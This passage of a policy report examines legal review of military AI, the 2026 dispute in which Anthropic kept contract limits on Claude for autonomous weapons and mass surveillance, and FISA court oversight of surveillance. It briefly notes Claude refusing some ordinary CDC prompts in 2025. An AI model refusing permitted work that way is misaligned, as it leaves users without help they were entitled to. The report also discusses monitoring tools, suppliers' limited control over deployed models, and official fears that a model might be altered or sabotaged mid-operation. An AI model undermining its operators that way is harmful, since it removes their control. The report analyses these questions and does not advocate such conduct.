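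A reviewer who knew this could forbid attacks in heavy rain. Buchan proposes similar limits for an armed robot vehicle that can tell soldiers from civilians only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, and suggests giving commanders a checklist. Such limits work when the commander can see that a condition no longer holds. They are much less useful if the enemy has repainted its ships or tampered with the training data, because the boat may seem to be working normally while it picks the wrong targets.

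Reviewers also have trouble finding out why an AI system works. Buchan argues that if a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians in tests but nobody can explain how, its compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement". This seems too pessimistic about testing. A system that makes a mistake 5% of the time has about one chance in 28,000 of completing 200 independent trials without a mistake, so luck is a poor explanation for a perfect score. But the trials are evidence only about conditions like those in the tests, so an explanation would still be valuable.

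Buchan would require technical experts to satisfy the lawyers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts could not, the lawyers might restrict the system to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout its use. If even that was impossible or inadequate, the lawyers could refuse it. Under this standard, strict reviewers would approve few modern AI weapons unconditionally, since developers often cannot explain why a neural network made a particular choice.

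Reviewers also often don't hold the evidence they need. Goussac and Liivoja point out that the state must do the review, but its suppliers hold much of the necessary information and expertise. Trade secrets, secrecy rules and fear of liability can keep that information from the lawyers. Some reviewers may also lack the technical knowledge to ask for the right data.

### Software that recommends targets

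A legal review cannot help if the system is never submitted for one. Much military AI only gives people information or advice, and states differ on whether such tools need a review.

Buchan discusses three systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas. Lavender marked people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identified buildings and other structures to attack, and Where's Daddy? tracked people to their homes. Human analysts checked the recommendations and officers made the final decisions. Buchan still counts all three as means of warfare because they directly affected Israel's ability to attack, so Article 36 would cover them. It would not cover software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate. Israel, like the United States, has not joined the protocol, though it conducts legal reviews of new weapons.

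British policy supports Buchan's reading. The Ministry of Defence lists "software used for processing target data" among the things that need review. Norway's rules also require legal assessment of systems that support operational planning. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, and its army's definition of a weapon system includes only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. A program that recommends targets to an officer would probably not meet that definition, although it might if it were an integral part of a missile system. American lawyers may still advise on how to use such software, but it would not need the legal review that weapons need before purchase.

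The argument for leaving these tools out of review is that a person still decides and must obey the law. This is reasonable if the person has time to check each recommendation and has information that did not come from the software. When analysts have neither, the program in effect chooses the targets. A useful review would therefore have to examine how accurate the program is, how quickly people work, and what other information they can see.

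General-purpose models create a further difficulty because an armed force may buy one to summarise documents and later use it to rank targets. Buchan considers the similar case of a state that develops surveillance software for the police and then decides it would be useful in war. The review is due as soon as the state sees the military use. The same principle would require a new review of the general-purpose model when its use changed, but somebody would have to tell the lawyers, because the change may not involve a new purchase that would alert them.

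### When to review again

Buchan argues that a modified weapon is "new" under Article 36 only if the change is material. A program that defends a military network would need another review if engineers altered it to attack the enemy's network. A drone modified only to be lighter and use less fuel would not. As written, the 2016 British policy is stricter, since it requires further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability.

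In guidance from 2024 that Buchan quotes, Australia's defence department promised to extend legal review of autonomous weapons throughout their life, including while in service. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require continuous review. Goussac and Liivoja find a firmer basis for continuous review in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and ensure respect" for the laws of war. That duty is not limited to new weapons or to the period before their use. Buchan agrees that the duty requires some legal review but considers it narrower than Article 36, because it concerns only the laws of war and requires a check only before a weapon reaches the battlefield.

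A House of Lords committee asked the British government to show that its reviews could handle weapons that keep learning, and to set thresholds that would trigger a new review. The government's reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), lists controls before, during and after a weapon's use, including testing, monitoring and investigations. Drone Wars UK, a group critical of military drones, credits the Ministry of Defence in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) with accepting that its Article 36 process will need to change and that weapons may need retesting in new surroundings.

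A threshold is useful only if the lawyers have the data to apply it. Contracts could require suppliers to deliver test results before an update goes into service. British and Dutch procedures already do part of this. The British lawyers require test and trial results as soon as they are available. The Dutch committee can ask the manufacturer to run tests that meet the committee's own requirements, and it never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful. By setting those requirements, the committee avoids the problem in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, where the proposer designs the test.

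Monitoring a weapon in use would catch problems that come from the setting, provided that the system keeps good records and someone can switch it off. If the weapon learns, however, monitoring may reveal an unlawful change only after an unlawful attack. It would be safer to let the system learn from its missions but install each new version only after engineers have tested it and, if necessary, lawyers have reviewed it. The weapon would then adapt more slowly, which could be a real disadvantage against an enemy that changes its tactics every week.

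### Too many updates for a few lawyers

All of these proposals require staff. A team of three lawyers, as Britain had in 2016, would have about 660 working days a year between them. If a full review took 13 days of their combined time and they were responsible for 30 AI systems that were each updated monthly, they could fully review only about 50 of the 360 updates each year.

- Reviewing all 360 updates would take 4,680 days, the full-time work of about 21 lawyers.
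- If only one update in ten is material, the full reviews would take 468 days.
- Deciding which updates are material, at half a day each, would take another 180 days. The team would then have 12 days left for every other weapon the country was buying.

These figures are invented, but they show why limiting review to material changes saves less time than it seems. If the lawyers let the engineers decide which changes are material, they save 180 days but rely on the people they are checking to tell them when a check is needed. The team could also hurry, but it would then resemble Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss.

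Hiring more lawyers would help, and a few dozen salaries cost little compared with most weapons programmes. Lawyers who also understand machine learning are harder to find. The team could save time by approving limits in advance. For the drone boat, the team might require an error rate below 2% in each type of weather it may attack in, and forbid any new type of target. Engineers would run the same tests after each update and send the lawyers only the versions that failed or fell outside the limits. The lawyers would have to change some of the tests without warning so that suppliers could not prepare for them.

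### Grounds for refusal

Even a well-staffed team can apply only existing law. Goussac and Liivoja's more fundamental objection is that a national review cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of AI it should forbid. Some lawyers look for an answer in the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. If the clause were an independent test, a reviewer could perhaps refuse a weapon for leaving the decision to kill a person to a machine. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this reading and that the clause only helps to interpret other rules.

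The British government has relied on existing law partly to avoid new restrictions. In its reply to the Lords, it declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, warning that such definitions tend to become the starting point for a treaty banning some of these weapons. It argued that existing law already prohibits the irresponsible conduct that worried the committee. If so, military lawyers have to recognise that conduct in advance, as they review each weapon, and they have no legal ground to refuse a weapon they find abhorrent but lawful.

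## A supplier's right to refuse: Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

Military lawyers can refuse a weapon only on legal grounds, but a company that sells to the armed forces can also refuse lawful uses by writing limits into its contract. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on terms that barred the Pentagon from using its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract without these limits. When Anthropic refused, the government told its agencies to stop using the company's products and labelled it a supply-chain risk. The two sides were apparently still in court in early December.

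### A contract limit compared with an approval right

A limit like this works partly like an approval right, and Anthropic had no authority over anyone at the Pentagon. But unlike most approval-only bodies, Anthropic did not review individual proposals. It ruled out two kinds of use in advance and left the department to decide everything else.

Case-by-case exceptions would have made Anthropic more like an oversight body that approves or refuses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders raised the idea at a meeting on December 4, 2025, and that the department would have had to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits that followed, described this as an offer.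 Michael called it a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". His objection is a good one in a fast battle, when a commander cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, but it is weaker for a surveillance programme that takes months to plan. Michael is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, so he knew from his own job what an approval role involves.

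The comparison with an oversight body fails because Anthropic is a private company with interests of its own. It wrote the limits itself and had no duty to hear the department's reasons, and voters cannot replace its executives. Refusing may even have helped its business. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that public adoption of Claude surged after the government acted. Commercial interests could lead a company to refuse too much to win customers, or too little to protect its contracts.

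### From a new contract rule to a ban

Since March 2025, the Pentagon had been using versions of Claude made for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, as well as weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not treat these restrictions as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

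That autumn, while discussing a new Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. His concern about surveillance was more with the law, which Congress and the courts had developed before AI could analyse information about Americans on a large scale.

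Relations worsened after a sensitive military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael said an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another defence supplier, had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop it.

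On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

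Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies began cutting off access that day.

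The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the two laws send challenges to different places.

| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court in California | Blocks the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the first designation while the case continues |
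| April 8 | Court of appeals in Washington | Refuses to suspend the second designation |
| August 27 | District court in California | Rules for Anthropic on most claims and grants a permanent injunction |
| September 25 | Court of appeals in Washington | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied partly on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum supporting the designation. The government's reasons also changed. Officials first warned that Anthropic might alter or switch off Claude during an operation. After the company showed that it had no such access, they said they feared it might sabotage a future version.

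The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as covering secret attacks, not open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the department had skipped important safeguards. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while still negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

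The Washington court considered a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but wrote that the legal test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon made the designation because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

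Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The majority's reading fits the words "any person", but AI companies routinely train their models to refuse some requests. Under that reading, the department could designate almost any of them a supply-chain risk if it objected to what the company's model refuses.

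According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Washington court agreed that the department had not followed the required procedure before acting, but called the error harmless. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing quotes the majority as reasoning that a proper procedure would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This reasoning weakens a company's claim to a hearing when the official has already made up his mind, even though the company especially needs one then.

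On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

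Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of its contractors' work for the department. Contractors have to act only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. They can still use Claude for other customers, and the rest of the federal government can still buy it.

### What other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon had little trouble finding replacements. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. By May 1 the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Hegseth's January instruction applied to all AI contracts, so these suppliers presumably accepted any lawful use, though this is inferred from the instruction, not the contracts.

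OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was writing about a competitor just after losing the Pentagon's business. If "safety layer" means technical safeguards, they could be more effective than a promise in a contract, because they would work even if nobody at OpenAI knew what the department was doing. They could also expose OpenAI to the argument that defeated Anthropic in Washington, since a safeguard that blocks a lawful task limits what the model can do.

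It is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract. The committee can hold back the release of a new model, but the published terms of its powers do not settle whether a contract that opens an existing model to new uses counts as a release.

Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

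### Who should decide on lawful uses

The first argument for the Pentagon is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. A right to veto lawful operations would also belong to suppliers with worse judgement than Anthropic. An executive with business in a hostile country, for example, could refuse to help defend one of its neighbours.

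Commanders also need tools that work as expected. An operation may depend on dozens of suppliers, and nobody could plan it around dozens of private lists of forbidden uses. Such lists are also vague about borderline cases. For example, it is unclear how many people an agency must watch before surveillance becomes "mass". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The fear of unexpected refusals had some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

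The case for Anthropic is that a seller may decline work it considers unsafe, especially when it knows the product better than the buyer. A use can be lawful even if the model can't perform it reliably. Lawyers might approve an autonomous attack in principle, for example, even if the model often mistakes lorries for missile launchers. Anthropic had tested Claude for years, so its warning was evidence about the model's reliability as well as a policy preference.

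A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" also agrees to rules that do not exist yet. The buyer's lawyers usually decide first what the law allows, and the rules can change after the supplier signs. Pentagon policy sets many of the restrictions on American autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered a rewrite of that policy in June 2026. In surveillance, the effect of existing law can also change. An agency may lawfully hold a great deal of scattered information about people because nobody has time to read it all. If AI can combine that information into a profile of every citizen, the same law permits much more intrusive surveillance.

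The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News. If so, the two limits would have prevented little that the department wanted to do, and the main dispute was over who had the right to set them.

The argument from accountability shows that no company should be able to stop the armed forces from doing something lawful, but not that every company must help. Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from using another model, and several were available. The government's case would be much stronger if only one supplier could do an essential job, because a refusal would then amount to a veto. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act for needs of that kind. But officials would then have to argue that they could not do without the company, which would be hard to reconcile with calling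 it a security threat.

Accountability is also a reason for Congress to decide. Hegseth set the any-lawful-use rule without a vote, and a law on either use would have more democratic authority than his memorandum or Anthropic's terms.

### What Anthropic could see and do

Michael wrote that Anthropic sought an "operational veto". The technical evidence before Lin shows that the company had little control over a model after delivering it.

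- Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts.
- A monitoring tool gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the tool could not block anything.
- Anthropic could not alter a deployed model or shut it down.
- The department and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it, and the department decided when to install it.

Suppose an agency broke the contract by using Claude to score the private messages of millions of Americans for risk. The prompts and scores would stay inside a government system. Claude might refuse some of the requests because of its training, but it would not report them to Anthropic. The company would probably find out only from a journalist, a contractor who talked about it, or an employee willing to leak secrets.

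The Maduro operation shows that even asking questions was risky for Anthropic. Whatever the executive meant by questioning the use of Claude, talking to another supplier was one of the few ways Anthropic could learn about that use. Michael's memorandum then cited the questioning as worsening the company's hostile posture. A reviewer will soon stop asking questions if they are treated as evidence of disloyalty. By contrast, Zico Kolter's committee at OpenAI has often asked for more data, and he reported no pushback when it used its authority.

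If Anthropic had discovered a breach, it could have complained, gone to court or stopped supplying new models. A lawsuit would have been slow, and much of the evidence would have been classified. Refusing to supply new models would have hurt the department only gradually, as its existing model became outdated. The company could not switch off a model it had already delivered, so even ending the contract would have worked only if the department stopped using the model.

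The limits therefore depended mostly on the Pentagon keeping its word. They could still have had some effect, because many officials will not knowingly break a contract and a department lawyer could have cited the terms when advising against a programme. But the limits were much weaker than a veto over operations or a reliable protection for the public.

### The price of refusing

What a buyer will accept from a supplier depends on the buyer's alternatives, as it does for the residents in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Suppose the Pentagon values Claude without limits at 100 points and the best rival without limits at 90. It will accept limits on Claude that reduce its value by less than 10 points. If the rival improves to 98, the Pentagon will accept only limits that reduce Claude's value by less than 2. If every good supplier insisted on the same limits, the alternative would be to have no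 advanced model at all, and the department would accept much stricter limits. By May 2026 at least eight other companies were supplying AI for its classified systems, so Anthropic had little bargaining power left. At most, its refusal kept Claude out of two uses, but it did not keep any other model out of them.

Any buyer may drop a supplier that refuses its terms, and Lin's ruling expressly left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but the government went much further. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that means only $2 billion, the threatened loss was ten times the value of the whole agreement. A smaller company that depended on federal work might not have survived long enough to win in court.

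The courts reduced the harm Anthropic suffered for refusing but did not end it. Lin blocked the broadest measures within four weeks. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The Washington ruling left Anthropic shut out of the Pentagon's business.

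Anthropic was a large company with other customers and many supporters. Other suppliers have watched what happened to it, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Some suppliers may now avoid asking for limits in their own contracts. If no more suppliers refuse, an outsider will not know whether they have no objections or are afraid to raise them, and an IRB's refusal rate is ambiguous in the same way.

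## Judges who approve secret surveillance: the FISA court and Britain's Judicial Commissioners

Courts that approve secret surveillance have left a much better record than AI suppliers' dealings with the Pentagon, where nobody can count the limits that suppliers decide not to ask for. For more than forty years, American agencies have needed a judge's consent to wiretap suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States, and officials publish yearly counts of the judges' decisions. Most of these cases have nothing to do with AI, but few other bodies have ruled on security agencies' requests so often and for so long. Investigators have also checked some of the applications against the agencies' own files, which almost never happens with the other bodies in this report.

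### How an application reaches the judge

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It was responding to concern about surveillance without warrants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The Chief Justice of the United States chooses the court's eleven members from federal district judges, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The agencies that request surveillance therefore have no say in who reviews their requests.

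*Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), from the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, describes how the FBI applies to the FISA court for approval of surveillance.

1. An FBI agent writes down the facts of the case. They must give probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the phone, account or building in question.
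2. FBI supervisors and lawyers approve the request, and a Justice Department lawyer turns it into an application.
3. The department sends the court a draft, at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court's legal staff and judges ask questions, and the department revises the draft or adds facts.
4. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that the agency needs the surveillance for foreign intelligence and cannot reasonably get the information by normal means. The attorney general or another senior official approves the final version.
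5. A judge rules. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

James Boasberg, a former member of the court, told a privacy conference that a judge might ask, for example, how the FBI knows that the target will use a certain computer, "as opposed to his wife", according to Law360. A judge can find gaps in the FBI's argument this way, but not facts that the FBI has left out.

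Normally only the government appears before the FISA court, because a suspect who knew about the hearing would stop using the phone. Judges also hear only one side when the police want an ordinary wiretap, but a defendant may be able to challenge that wiretap later. FISA orders have generally escaped such challenges, so an agent has less reason to worry that a defense lawyer will check the facts in the application.

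### Two ways to count refusals

The FISA court refused only about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, which is why it has a reputation as a rubber stamp. Those totals covered only final applications. By that stage, the government usually knew the judge's objections and had fixed or dropped the weak applications.

Since 2015 the courts have published their own figures. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a draft as refused if the government dropped it after learning the court would not approve it. It counts an order as modified if the court made a substantive change, such as shortening the surveillance, narrowing the description of the target or demanding extra reports. By this count, the court approved 79% of applications unchanged in 2016 and 71% in 2017, according to The Washington Times (2018). The figures below cover wiretaps and physical searches.

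| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Refused in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Refused in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |
| Total decided | 307 | 257 |

The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the court refused none of the 250 final applications that involved electronic surveillance and modified eight (3%). It also reported the courts' own, higher count for that year, in which judges changed or refused at least part of 100 of 257 proposals (39%).

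The higher figure is a better guide to the court's influence, but it includes minor changes, such as one more report to the judge, and leaves out cases in which the government added facts to satisfy the judge but the order stayed the same. The increase from 26% in 2024 to 39% in 2025 could mean that the judges became stricter, that the applications got worse or that new legal duties gave the judges more to object to. The percentages alone are not enough to tell which, and the same is true of the refusal rates of medical review boards.

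A notable refusal may be missing from the table. In January 2025 the court rejected a surveillance technique because the government had not shown, as the statute requires, probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor (ODNI, 2025). The courts had listed one wiretap application as undecided at the end of 2024, and they reported its outcome separately from the 257 proposals of 2025. If that was the application refused in January, neither column includes it.

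The counts also give every decision equal weight. Under Section 702, a part of FISA added in 2008, the court does not approve individual targets. It reviews the government's general certifications and its rules for choosing foreign targets abroad and handling their messages. In 2025 the programme had an estimated 349,823 targets, while the court's individual wiretap orders covered fewer than 1,000. The court issued three orders on Section 702 that year. ODNI reported that the court refused a new certification for surveillance of the drug trade on February 20 and approved one on April 9. The refusal delayed a whole category of surveillance for seven weeks, which matters far more than narrowing a single wiretap order.

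### What the FBI left out about Carter Page

In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to surveil Carter Page, an American who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign and whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. The court renewed it three times, for about 11 months in all. A different judge approved each of the four applications.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) identified at least 17 significant errors and omissions. Seven were in the first application and carried over into the renewals, which added ten more. Among them were the following:

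- Another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and he had told it about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer. The FBI cited those dealings as evidence against Page without telling the court that he had disclosed them.
- Much of the case rested on Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's Russian ties. The FBI told the court that Steele's past reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". Steele's FBI handler said that most of it was uncorroborated and that none had ever served in a criminal case.
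- Steele's main source later contradicted important parts of the reports. In two renewals the FBI told the court only that this source was "truthful and cooperative".
- Page had denied to an FBI informant that he had met two powerful Russians. The FBI left this out but quoted other remarks of his that seemed to support its theory.

A judge could hardly have discovered any of this by asking questions, because even the right question would probably have drawn the same false answers that officials received. The Justice Department lawyer who drafted the first application asked the FBI agent whether Page had a relationship with the other agency. The agent answered, wrongly, that it was "dated" and outside the relevant period. Before the last renewal, an FBI supervisor wanted a definite answer to the same question. An FBI lawyer then altered an email from the other agency by inserting the words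 "not a source", and the supervisor signed the application.

More reviewers would not have helped either. The first application went through more layers of review than usual, and several senior officials read it, but they all depended on what the same few agents had told them. The inspector general's team found the omissions because it did not have to rely on those agents and could examine more than a million documents and interview over 100 witnesses.

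The team found no documents or testimony showing that political bias influenced the decision to seek the order, or that the case agents deliberately misled anyone, but it received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The Justice Department later concluded that at least two of the four applications lacked probable cause. The judges were worse off than the reviewer in Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model, because in that model the proposer designs the test but reports the result honestly.

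### An audit of 29 other files

The inspector general checked a sample of other applications to see whether the Page case was an exception. Since 2001, the FBI's "Woods Procedures" have required agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every fact they give the court. The FBI introduced them after the court complained about errors in 75 applications.

Auditors visited eight FBI offices and selected 29 of the 3,399 applications against Americans from a five-year period. The files for four were missing, and the other 25 all had apparent errors or unsupported claims. The Justice Department eventually told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications. It considered four of the errors material but did not think any had affected a finding of probable cause. In one of the four, the FBI had told the court that a target supported a certain organisation but had not mentioned evidence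 that the target had said so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.

The FBI played down the findings. The first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual claims, of which 64 were wrong, only one of them materially. An error rate of 2.4% is fairly low for long documents about secret investigations and suggests most agents were not inventing evidence. The inspector general worried more about the attitude of some field staff, who had dismissed 30 of the auditors' queries about what turned out to be real errors.

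However, the auditors checked only whether each file supported what the agents had written. They did not search for contrary evidence that the agents had left out, and such omissions were the main problem in the Page case. The audit is therefore reassuring about whether agents invent facts, but it is little help in judging how often the FBI withholds facts that favour the target. The sample was also small and not random.

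### What the 2024 law changed

In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. Several of the rules in ODNI's summary of the Act correspond to specific failures in the Page case.

| Failure in the Page case | Rule since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Agents left out facts in Page's favour | The applicant must include potentially exculpatory facts that it knows, and certify that the application is accurate and complete |
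| Each application went to a different judge | The same judge generally handles every renewal against an American |
| The FBI relied on research with a political purpose | The FBI must disclose where such material came from and corroborate it |
| An FBI lawyer altered an email | Officials who intentionally mislead the court face mandatory discipline, up to dismissal |

Keeping the same judge is an easy and sensible change. Renewal applications must also summarise what the earlier surveillance produced, so a judge who remembers the original suspicions can notice if months of listening have not confirmed them. The duty to disclose is harder to enforce because it covers only what the applicant knows. The supervisor who signed the last Page renewal believed the altered email, so an honest certificate of accuracy would have changed nothing. The duty should still make agents search their files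 more carefully, since they can no longer easily excuse an omission by saying they thought the fact was unimportant.

The court can also hear from outside lawyers, known as amici curiae, who may argue for privacy or explain technology. It must appoint at least one when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The 2024 law extended the requirement to Section 702 reviews, with a further exception if an appointment would cause undue delay. In 2024 the court and its appeal court made seven appointments and did not use either exception, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. ODNI noted that an outside lawyer also took part in the case that ended in the January 2025 refusal.

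These lawyers can do a lot when the government interprets the law too broadly, but they would probably have done little in the Page case, where the problem was factual. The court might not have been required to appoint one, and a lawyer who saw only the application would not have known about Page's work with the other agency.

After the court approves surveillance, the government must tell it about every compliance incident the government identifies. The court can then hold hearings, demand a remedy, or limit or end the surveillance. The judges can therefore do more than approve or refuse, but they can act only on violations that somebody has noticed and reported.

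### The search filters of March 2026

Section 702 surveillance targets foreigners abroad, but it also picks up messages from Americans in touch with them. An FBI employee who wants to search the collected messages for information about an American must write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days.

On March 17, 2026, a FISA court judge objected to software filters that let analysts narrow a set of results to one American's messages without these steps. The judge considered this a search and ordered the government to rebuild the filters, according to press reports summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, but authorised the programme for another year. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing, and no outcome is public.

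Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that the agencies did not log these searches as searches, so nobody audited them. FBI director Kash Patel said that more than 99% of the bureau's searches followed the rules. That figure could be correct for the searches it covers but leave out those that broke the rules most completely.

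The public knows about the ruling only because The New York Times reported on it, according to The American Prospect (2026). The 2024 law gave the government 180 days to publish the opinion or a summary, but that deadline passed on September 13 and the ruling was still secret in late October. The judge's reasons for renewing the programme are therefore unknown. One likely reason is that refusing would have stopped surveillance of some 350,000 foreign targets to correct a fault in how analysts searched the results. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a reviewer has less power when the default that follows a refusal is very harmful.

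A short renewal might have solved the problem, since the courts count shortening the requested authority as a modification. If the judge had approved three months instead of a year, the programme would have continued and the government would have had to return soon with repaired filters. It is not publicly known whether the judge considered this.

The judge's renewal, which runs until March 17, 2027, also allowed surveillance to continue after the law that created the programme lapsed, which the judge may not have expected. On June 11 the House rejected a short extension of that law, Section 702, and it expired the next day. In April the House had passed a longer renewal with monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially,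 according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

### Britain's double lock

British law requires two approvals for the most intrusive surveillance, such as intercepting calls or hacking into a phone. A minister, or a police chief in some cases, first decides that the warrant is justified. The warrant normally cannot take effect until a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, also approves it. The UK government's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* calls this the "double lock". By the end of 2018 it covered all applications by the intelligence agencies to use intrusive powers, according to *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report*, from the commissioners' own office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO).

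The American system also requires two approvals, since the attorney general or another senior official must approve an application before the judge sees it. In both countries the second reviewer mostly reads the same papers as the first. Suppose that 60 of 100 unjustified applications have a weakness that is visible on paper, and that in the other 40 an agent has left out an important fact. If each reviewer independently catches half of the visible weaknesses, the two together stop 45 of the 60 and none of the 40. A third reviewer who read the same papers and also caught half would stop seven or eight more, but none of the applications with missing facts.

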